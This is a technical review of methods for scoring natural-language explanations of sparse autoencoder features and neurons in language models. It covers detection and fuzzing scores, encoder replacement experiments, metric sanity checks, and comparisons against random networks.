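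For about 500 features, explanations based on passages sampled equally from each tenth of the activation range had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for explanations based only on the most strongly activating passages. The difference is small, and the test favoured the broader explanations because its passages were sampled the same way. Explanations from the top passages were better for ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but worse for recognising weak activations. They may therefore be more useful for understanding what a feature means when it activates strongly, while finding every place where it activates requires the broader explanations. Published labels rarely include enough information to tell which kind they are.

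Showing more passages raised the median detection score from 0.71 with 10 passages to 0.74 with 40, but the score was 0.73 with 60.

### Five ways to score an explanation

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. They argue that this matters more than predicting exact activations, as in simulation scoring, because most of the variation in a rarely active feature is between firing and not firing. Their usual test used 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages where it didn't.

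In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and five passages in random order, and judges whether the feature fires in each passage. The score is the share it gets right. Because the scorer judges whole passages, an explanation can score well without identifying the token responsible. The test is also easy when the passages where the feature doesn't fire are chosen at random. In the earlier example, a neuron fires on "stop" only after words like "don't", so an explanation that mentions only "stop" is faulty. If the test uses 100 passages where the neuron fires and 100 random ones where it doesn't, and one of the random passages contains "stop", the scorer gets 199 of the 200 right and the faulty explanation scores 0.995.

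In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are on random tokens. This checks the kind of token well but may reveal little about the context. The explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could easily accept a marked "is", but linking verbs occur almost everywhere, so the explanation was useless for picking out passages that activate the feature. Fuzzing can also be too lenient about position. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because in fuzzing the scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, not find the active part of a link. In the first version of the test, EleutherAI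 found that the scorer was very poor at spotting wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were random.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model's ability to predict text. For a passage x and explanation z, the researchers compute

v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability the scorer assigns to the passage and z₀ is a stock explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should make firing passages easier to predict than silent ones. The score is the chance that a random firing passage has a higher v than a random silent one, so 0.5 is again guesswork. It depends on the scorer adjusting its predictions to the explanation, which it may do poorly. An explanation about one comma also has much less effect on the probability of a whole passage than an explanation about banking does, so surprisal probably undervalues features tied to small details.

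Embedding scoring takes the least compute. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the score measures how reliably passages that activate the feature lie closer to the explanation than passages that don't. Like a search engine, it relies too heavily on general subject matter. One explanation about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 on simulation, and the simulator correctly picked out the word "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The explanation scored only 0.43 on embedding because that sentence is not similar to a description of conjunctions. Another explanation, about words for movement and progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the passages did mention movement, but the simulator chose the wrong words.

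These four scores test input claims. For output claims, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring:

S = Eₓ [ E(log p(z | i)) − E(log p(z | g)) ]

Here x is a prompt, g is the model's normal continuation, and i is its continuation with the feature turned up. A second language model reads each continuation and assigns a probability p to the explanation z as a description of what the text contains more of. E is an average, first over continuations and then over prompts. If the explanation's probability is 0.005 after the normal text and 0.02 after the altered text, that prompt contributes ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.39, to the average. Researchers estimate S from 30 prompts, with one pair of continuations for each.

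Any feature can look easy to explain if the intervention on it is strong enough, because the model then produces the same few words whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore compare features at equal intervention strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

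Intervention scoring identified features that would score poorly on the other tests. One feature made Gemma write words related to reputation, but it had no simple description in terms of inputs and its detection score was only 0.6. At the layer the team examined most closely, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Real features also had higher intervention scores than features of a random SAE, and explanations scored higher with their own features than with others. But the continuations were at most eight tokens long, too short to show slower effects. A Llama 3.1 8B explainer also wrote new explanations for this test, given the next tokens that each feature promoted, so a high score does not show that the feature's ordinary label, written from its inputs, is a good guide to its effects.

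### What the cheap scores agree on

The median explanation for the large Gemma SAE scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 on both for explanations paired with random features. Features from an SAE with random weights scored about 0.55. Neurons scored only slightly higher, at 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection, even when the team counted just the 32 most active neurons on each token. This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to explain than neurons.

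The scores measure different things. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, 0.44 between detection and simulation, and 0.15 between surprisal and simulation. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.59 with detection, and just over 0.3 with both surprisal and embedding. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, and a gap between two scores can show what kind of mistake an explanation contains.

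Cost limits how much anyone tests explanations. The paper estimates that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, using 100 passages per feature, and at least $3,600 by simulation. Embedding costs about $50. By these figures, testing an explanation by detection costs about 30 times as much as writing it.

The main weakness of the four input scores remains their use of random passages on which the feature doesn't fire, because these seldom include near misses. Delphi can now choose non-firing passages that resemble the firing ones, and can also show some of them to the explainer. Such controls have to suit the claim being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still fire when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. EleutherAI's first release also had a language model write ten passages to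 fit each explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the feature fired on none of the ten. The problem may have been the model that wrote the passages, but explanations that omit necessary context would give the same result.

### Sentences in place of the encoder

If the explanations were complete, a language model could replace the encoder, the half of an SAE that computes the feature activations. It would predict every activation from the text and the explanations, then pass its predictions to the decoder. The model being explained should then behave almost as before.

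This is a much harder test than detection, because the explanations have to be right about all the features that don't fire as well as the few that do. EleutherAI tried it on Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE at layer 11 with 131,000 features, of which about 50 fire on any one token. The researchers split the problem into three parts: identifying the features that fire, avoiding false positives among the rest, and predicting how strongly the active features fire.

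For the first two parts, EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B 32-token passages and asked it to identify which features fired on the last token, using only the features' explanations. The candidates were every feature that fired and 1,000 random ones that didn't. The share of firing features it identified (sensitivity) averaged 42% with explanations based on passages from the whole activation range and 34% with explanations based on the top-activating passages. It correctly identified about 90% of the features that didn't fire (specificity).

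A larger scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, did not help much; its sensitivity was 0.44. Fine-tuning the 8B model for the task improved its specificity but lowered its sensitivity to 0.28.

The missed features were mostly weak ones, which limits the damage. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of active features, with their real activations, and Gemma's predictions stayed about as close to the original as with the full SAE. Explanations that identify 42% of the active features can therefore keep Gemma's predictions fairly close to the original, provided that they identify the strongest features and don't mark inactive ones as active.

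### Thirteen thousand false alarms

Unfortunately, 90% specificity adds a great deal that is false. Of 131,000 features, about 130,950 are silent on a given token, and a scorer that is wrong about 10% of them produces

0.10 × 130,950 ≈ 13,100

false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.42, it also finds 0.42 × 50 = 21 of the features that fire. Its precision is 21 / (21 + 13,095), or 0.16%. For every feature it correctly calls active, it wrongly calls more than 600 others active.

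The table shows how this changes with specificity if sensitivity stays at 0.42:

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Firing features found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,095 | 21 | 0.16% |
| 99% | 1,310 | 21 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 131 | 21 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 13 | 21 | 62% |

EleutherAI concluded that the scorer would need to classify 99.9% to 99.99% of the silent features correctly. The experiment's F1 of 0.24 looks much better than the first row because each passage included only 1,000 silent features, which would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 13,000. Over the full set, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.003.

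Raising the scorer's confidence threshold did not solve the problem. With a threshold of at least 50%, the scorer predicted that about 9,000 features were active, and these included 40% of the features that actually were. With a threshold of more than 99.9%, it still predicted about 170, which almost never included the features that were actually active. The predicted features were mostly not similar to the active ones either. The researchers paired the two sets to make their decoder directions agree as well as possible, and the agreement was still low.

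The arithmetic also applies to a single feature and a large body of text, which is closer to how people use labels. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000, and someone uses its label to predict where, with the same average error rates. In a million tokens, they would correctly predict 420 of the 1,000 firings and raise 99,900 false alarms. A good label will have a much higher specificity than the average one, but a detection score of 0.9 on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages does not establish that.

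### How strongly a feature fires

After finding the right features, one would still have to predict their activations. EleutherAI made this easier by asking only about features known to be active. The scorer rated each feature's activation from 0 to 9. The correlation between these ratings and the real activations was 0.16 for explanations written from passages across the whole activation range and 0.21 for those written from the top passages. A correlation of 0.21 means that the ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in activations. The correlations were about 0.1 when the researchers compared the ratings with each activation's rank within its own feature's range.

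These numbers are lower than the simulation scores of about 0.3 that Paulo and colleagues report for similar explanations. Simulation includes all the tokens on which the feature is inactive, so a scorer can do better by predicting where the feature fires, even if it can't predict how strongly. Little of the correlation remained once those tokens were excluded.

This is unsurprising, because an explanation such as "references to the 1980s" doesn't indicate whether "1985" should activate the feature more strongly than "the Reagan years". An explanation could include such information, but the explainer is told to describe briefly what the examples have in common. An explanation is therefore not evidence of how strongly a feature activates, and a stronger activation doesn't necessarily mean that the text contains more of what the explanation describes.

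### Damage to the model's predictions

EleutherAI reported that replacing the whole encoder with explanations almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance. The researchers then tried an easier version, in which the scorer judged only the features that had actually fired, and each one it identified received its true activation. The only possible error was to miss an active feature. Even then, the KL divergence from Gemma's normal predictions sometimes exceeded 10 nats when the scorer missed some of the strongest features. Ten nats means that the two sets of probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000 on (geometric) average.

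In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) carried out the full replacement on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. They used both an SAE and a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3 8B predicted the activation of every feature on the last token of 10,000 passages, which took about 327 million predictions.

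The predictions were far too high at first, and the rewritten model performed as if it had hardly been trained. Paulo and Belrose then rescaled each feature's predictions so that they were zero, small or large as often as its real activations were. This removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct detections. With all 32,768 features replaced, the model's loss matched that of a version of Pythia that had seen only 10–15% of the training text. Deleting the layer's output altogether increased the loss by about as much.

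The explanations did not cause all of the damage. Inserting the transcoder with its own encoder had already reduced Pythia to the level of a version trained on 25% of its data. The rescaling was also imperfect, because it relied on too few predictions to estimate how often rare features should fire. When the researchers matched the predictions to the real activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer deleted. A real replacement wouldn't have that information, but Paulo and Belrose expect a larger sample to have a similar effect. They still mainly blame the explanations, whose specificity they put at about 80% before rescaling.

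Explanations with higher detection or fuzzing scores had higher sensitivity and specificity in both studies, and replacing the best-scoring features degraded Pythia less than replacing random ones. In the Gemma experiment, giving the scorer each explanation's fuzzing score raised its sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.58, a much larger gain than switching to the 70B model. The relation was uneven, and the scores did little to distinguish explanations near the top or bottom of the range. A detection score helps to rank explanations, but an explanation with a high score can still produce far too many false alarms.

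### The missing repeat

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the encoder replacement with the language models of 2026. This is a serious gap, because the scorers in both experiments were 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and a better scorer might not be overconfident. Moving from 8B to 70B barely raised sensitivity, which suggests that the explanations also lack needed information. Some features may also have no short explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a later EleutherAI project, warns that such scores are hard to separate from the quality of the explainer, so it scores features without writing explanations. A repeat that changed only the scorer would show how much of the 10% error rate is due to the scorer.

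*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes the most similar recent experiment, which replaces parts of a model with programs instead of sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote short Python programs to imitate attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. Replacing 25% of the heads with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by as little as 16% on average across three models. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads were replaced, so the match between program and head mattered.

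The result is encouraging but covers an easier problem. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and many heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, which is simple to program. In TinyLlama, one of the models, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Hayes and colleagues also write that natural-language descriptions cannot be substituted into a model. Paulo and Belrose had already done this, using a language model as an intermediary, but a program gives the same answer every time and is not affected by a scorer's overconfidence.

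Other work from 2026 rebuilds a model's state from text without going through separate features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this for single activations. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, adapted the approach to the total change that all 24 layers of a small Qwen model make to its state. One trained model described the change in a few bullet points, and a second rebuilt it from the description alone. With the rebuilt change, the Qwen model's top next-token prediction matched the original 29.5% of the time. Hao also checked 100 descriptions by hand, and only 20 were both plausible in context and right about which tokens the model had promoted or suppressed.

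## Whether the scores can tell a right explanation from a wrong one

EleutherAI's explanations got good detection scores, but they produced thousands of false positives per token when researchers used them in place of the encoder. A wrong explanation can score well, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats. An accurate explanation can also score well but be uninformative, because the feature it describes doesn't reflect anything the model learned. For example, a feature in a network with random weights may fire on the word "papers", and a label saying so is accurate. Better scoring can expose wrong explanations, but researchers have to compare the trained model with one that has learned nothing to find the uninformative ones.

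### The pets neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 published evaluation methods share a common form, which they call NeuronEval. Each method scores an explanation by comparing two vectors with a function s(a, c). The activation vector a contains the unit's activation on each test input, and the concept vector c records whether the explanation fits each input, as 1, 0 or a probability in between. The methods differ in which inputs they use, whether they split each input into tokens or pixels, who or what fills in c, and which function they use for s. In OpenAI's simulation scoring, GPT-4 fills in c and s is a correlation.

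The main example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The six test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The vector a marks the pictures where the neuron fires, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The vector c marks the pictures that an explanation fits, so c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and is all ones for "animal". The table includes intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the explanation fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

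| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives. In a very common test, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, so "animal" would pass it.

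They think most real mistakes are explanations that are too general, like "animal", or too specific, like "dog". An explanation is too general if it leaves out necessary context. For example, "birds" is too general for a neuron that fires only on flying birds. An explanation is too specific if it names only one of the several unrelated things that activate a polysemantic neuron.

### Removing and adding labels

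Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores fall when an explanation is too specific or too general. They took units with a known concept and altered the concept vector, c. In the missing-labels test, they changed each 1 in c to 0 with probability one half, which makes the concept too specific. In the extra-labels test, they changed random zeros to ones until c had about twice as many ones, which makes the concept too general. A reliable score should drop in both tests.

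The researchers set a low bar, scaling every score to run from 0 to 1 and counting any average drop of more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score dropped for over 90% of units in each test, both on real units from eight settings with vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real units for some of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Dropped when labels were missing | Dropped when there were extra labels | Passed |
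|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | No |

Only the first five metrics passed, and two others were borderline. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means, and AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold.

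Most of the failures occur because the features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 100,000 passages, and an explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. The mistake lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9999, but it lowers F1 to 0.67, IoU to 0.5 and the correlation to about 0.71. On units that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels, but SAE features are designed to fire rarely.

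Many projects use balanced accuracy under another name. It is the average of a scorer's accuracy on inputs where the feature fires and its accuracy on inputs where the feature is silent. A detection score on equal numbers of firing and silent passages estimates this average. In the example above, balanced accuracy would be 0.99995 for an explanation that is wrong half the time it applies. The score of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, is also the share of passages that a judge classifies correctly, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

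These scores are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests 100 neurons with 10 firing and 10 silent passages each. It reports an accuracy of 0.866 for its sparse model and 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well. Since the test was the same for both models, this is reasonable evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions are specific enough.

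Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose function they already knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and measured how highly the correct pairs ranked, where 1 is perfect and roughly 0 is chance. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. Precision and balanced accuracy fail the label tests but still scored 0.80 each, so metrics that are weak at rejecting nearly correct explanations can be almost as good as the others at rejecting explanations that belong to other neurons.

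A good score must pass the label tests, but passing them is not enough to make a score good. The researchers used correct labels throughout, whereas an explanation of a language feature usually depends on a scorer's judgement of which passages fit. The results were almost the same when they added labels from a real broader category instead of random labels, which might seem artificial. They also worry that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

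### Why top-and-random sampling fails

Pearson correlation passed the label tests when the inputs were a uniform sample, but failed with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version that drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most and another 25 at random. The score then behaves much like recall because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out in their audit of OpenAI's scores, the random inputs seldom include one that shows an explanation is too general. If an explanation wrongly fits an extra 0.2% of inputs, 25 random inputs would include one of them only 4.9% of the time.

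The fault therefore affects any test that uses many top-activating inputs and few others, including the one in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. On the units with known functions, switching from uniform to top-and-random sampling reduced the result for correlation from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below the result for recall.

One remedy is to test on random text alone, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* did in 2023. The scores were much lower than with top-and-random sampling, though SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers. But rare features seldom fire in random text, so this test needs a very large sample, and according to the paper, its own sample may have undervalued SAE features for this reason.

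### Negatives that nearly fit

Choosing the passages that do not activate a feature well takes fewer resources than collecting many more of them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select non-activating sentences that are similar to activating ones. They found that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

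The choice of silent passages can change a score greatly. For the neuron that fires on "stop" only after words like "don't", the faulty explanation "stop" scored 0.995 when the silent passages were random. It would score 0.50, no better than guessing, if all 100 silent passages contained "stop" in other phrases.

Ma and colleagues also changed how they write explanations. They divide each explanation into separate components, so it can describe the several meanings of a polysemantic feature, and refine it step by step using a tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the explanations.

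*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to features that seemed to represent reasoning. A language model wrote counterexamples to each candidate, and the researchers found no genuine reasoning feature. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes cases where paraphrasing the reasoning texts that most activated a feature stopped it from firing. It suggests that sparse autoencoders can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. Random negatives would rarely reveal this, since most random text contains neither reasoning nor the phrases that go with it.

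### Four measures for one description

A single score does not show what is wrong with an explanation, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores, each from 0 to 1.

- **Clarity** measures whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages from the description, and the researchers compare their activations with those of random natural passages. If P is the chance that a written passage activates the feature more than a random one, clarity is |2P − 1|.
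- **Responsiveness** uses natural passages from different parts of the activation range. A language model rates each as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. The researchers discard the middle group and apply the clarity formula to the other two.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations occur only with the concept. It is low if other subjects also activate the feature strongly, as with a polysemantic feature.
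- **Faithfulness** concerns output. If R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature set to zero, and R is the highest share that any other setting produces, faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is lower than R₀.

One feature activated on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated the feature did contain the word. Clarity was low because the text a model wrote when prompted to write about belts didn't activate it. Another feature activated on "each" but also on many unrelated common words, and had low clarity and purity.

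Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated text, such as clarity, favour explanations that are too specific. If a neuron fires on every day of the week, "Wednesday" should get a high clarity score, since text about Wednesday activates the neuron and most random text does not. The mistake would show up in the purity score, because the other six days also activate the neuron strongly.

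Puri and colleagues tested published descriptions on 1,000 randomly chosen units from one layer of each model. Many of Transluce's descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally above average in clarity and responsiveness, and below average in purity. The researchers' own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attributed this to Transluce training its explainer on descriptions selected by simulation score, which is closer to clarity than to the other measures.

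FADE still depends on a language model's judgement. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not expressing a concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and 45% of those it rated as partially expressing it. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B agreed on only 64%, 21% and 22% respectively. GPT-4o's ratings can be wrong, but the low agreement on partial cases is a good reason to discard those cases.

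### Scoring a feature without a sentence

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2026), Paulo and Belrose score features without having anyone explain them, so that the explainer's skill doesn't affect the score. In their intruder test, a person or language model sees five passages with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature, and the intruder activates other features but not this one. The person or model has to pick the intruder, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

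The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the four passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activation range. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. People could therefore recognise a pattern in many of the features without an explanation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The features were usually easier for people than for Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too intricate for people. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, accuracy was only 27%, and the correlation with human scores was 0.52.

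The researchers then compared the human intruder scores with several automatic scores for the same features.

| Automatic score | Needs an explanation | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder test by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Example embedding adapts EleutherAI's embedding score by comparing passages with others on which the feature does or doesn't fire, instead of with an explanation. It takes little compute, but it worked poorly before Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the embedding model, when its correlation with the human scores was 0.42. They fine-tuned the model on about 300 features that already scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the method is not entirely independent of explanations.

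Fuzzing did as well as the tests without explanations, so requiring a written explanation does not by itself make a score worse. Detection did much worse, perhaps because, unlike fuzzing and the intruder test, it does not mark tokens. All of these correlations concern how features are ranked. An intruder test cannot show that a particular explanation is right, and the passage that does not activate the feature rarely resembles the ones that do closely enough to be a hard test.

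A variant of the test showed that a one-sentence explanation may not fit a feature's whole activation range. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the range. When four passages came from the top tenth and one activated the feature weakly, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If most features stood for one thing that is either present or absent, accuracy should have been close to 20%. In the reverse case, with a strong passage among weak ones, accuracy was only about 13%, so the features did not behave like simple scales of intensity either.

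### Good scores from random networks

All the tests so far measure whether an explanation or a pattern fits a feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examine whether a good fit shows that the model learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights.

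Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, which removed even the token's identity. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

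For Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smallest models. Results were similar with ten times as much SAE training data and with SAEs of other sizes.

The examples show how this happens. Features of the random copies fired on "papers", on "trainers" or on "small", and explanations that mention these words are easy to write and check. The explainer could still fail, as it did for a feature that fired on the fragment "lat", whose explanation began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". That explanation is bad, but an accurate one for "papers" would have no fault for a better scorer to detect. An intruder test would presumably also rate the "papers" feature highly.

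A random network can have such features because text is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most passages. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries and D gives each entry a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, though new ones, so an SAE may be able to recover z. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may even make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the sparsity already in the text matters more.

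Another random baseline is an SAE with large parts left untrained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), such SAEs got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The paper also found that trained SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such results as a problem of statistics. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes testing an interpretability result against what the same method finds in randomised networks. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value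 is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.0099.

The paper tried this on linear probes rather than generated explanations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT beat guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. On identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. Running the test on explanation scores would take far more computation, because each random network would need its own SAE, explanations and scores.

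### Replies to the random-network result

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the SAE features of trained models and those of the random copies. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the random copies, entropy was low and did not increase with depth. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and a high explanation score. Explanations of those features describe something that the random copies lacked. The average score obscures this difference because it gives an explanation such as "papers" the same weight as an explanation of a more abstract concept.

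Earlier experiments had also separated trained from random networks. Bricken and colleagues did so with explanation scores in a one-layer model, which agrees with the wider gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Their evidence comes from one family of models and one collection of text, so the overlap may not be as large elsewhere.

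Another reply is that a random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE that finds the word "papers" in it has found something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for its probes. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and survives random layers, so the trained model should get credit only for what it adds. By the same reasoning, a fuzzing score of 0.8 is little evidence of learning if a random copy of the model also gets 0.8, but the label may still accurately describe where the feature fires.

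The paper also exempts exploratory work that aims to produce hypotheses instead of testing them. This exemption reasonably covers writing explanations for a random sample of features to look for hypotheses, but it doesn't cover citing the average score as evidence that the features are the model's own concepts.

Even in a trained model, a feature can depend more on the SAE's training run than on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random starting points. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was a single direction that accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations. Each SAE rebuilt this direction from a different set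 of features. When the researchers removed it before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models recurred across runs. A label can accurately describe when an unmatched feature fires, but it would probably not describe any feature in a second SAE trained on the same model.

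## Explanations tested by changing the feature

A label can accurately describe when a feature fires and still miss how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the idea of war in the model's output. Together, these descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer given only the sentences on which the feature fires would probably have produced a label about business, and a good detection score would not have revealed the omission.

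### Three ways to describe a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of description, all written by GPT-4o mini. The first, MaxAct, is the usual kind and is based on the passages that activate a feature most. For SAE features, the researchers took these descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels.

The second kind, VocabProj, requires no text at all. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model considers it. One can apply the same step to the direction d that a feature adds to the state:

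w = W · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this last step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w, which the feature promotes, and the 50 with the lowest, which it suppresses.

For the third kind, TokenChange, the researchers ran the model on 32 random passages, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit. The explainer received the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike VocabProj, which treats the feature as if it acted directly on the output, TokenChange also captures the feature's effects through later layers.

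The researchers also combined the three methods, either by giving the explainer all the raw material at once or by joining the three finished descriptions.

### Scores for inputs and outputs

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's peak activation was higher on average in the first group. This is lenient, since "animal" would pass for a neuron that fires only on pets if one of the first five sentences mentioned a dog. But if a feature does not activate on any of the ten sentences, the averages tie at zero and the description fails, so a random description of a rarely active feature would pass far less than 50% of the time.

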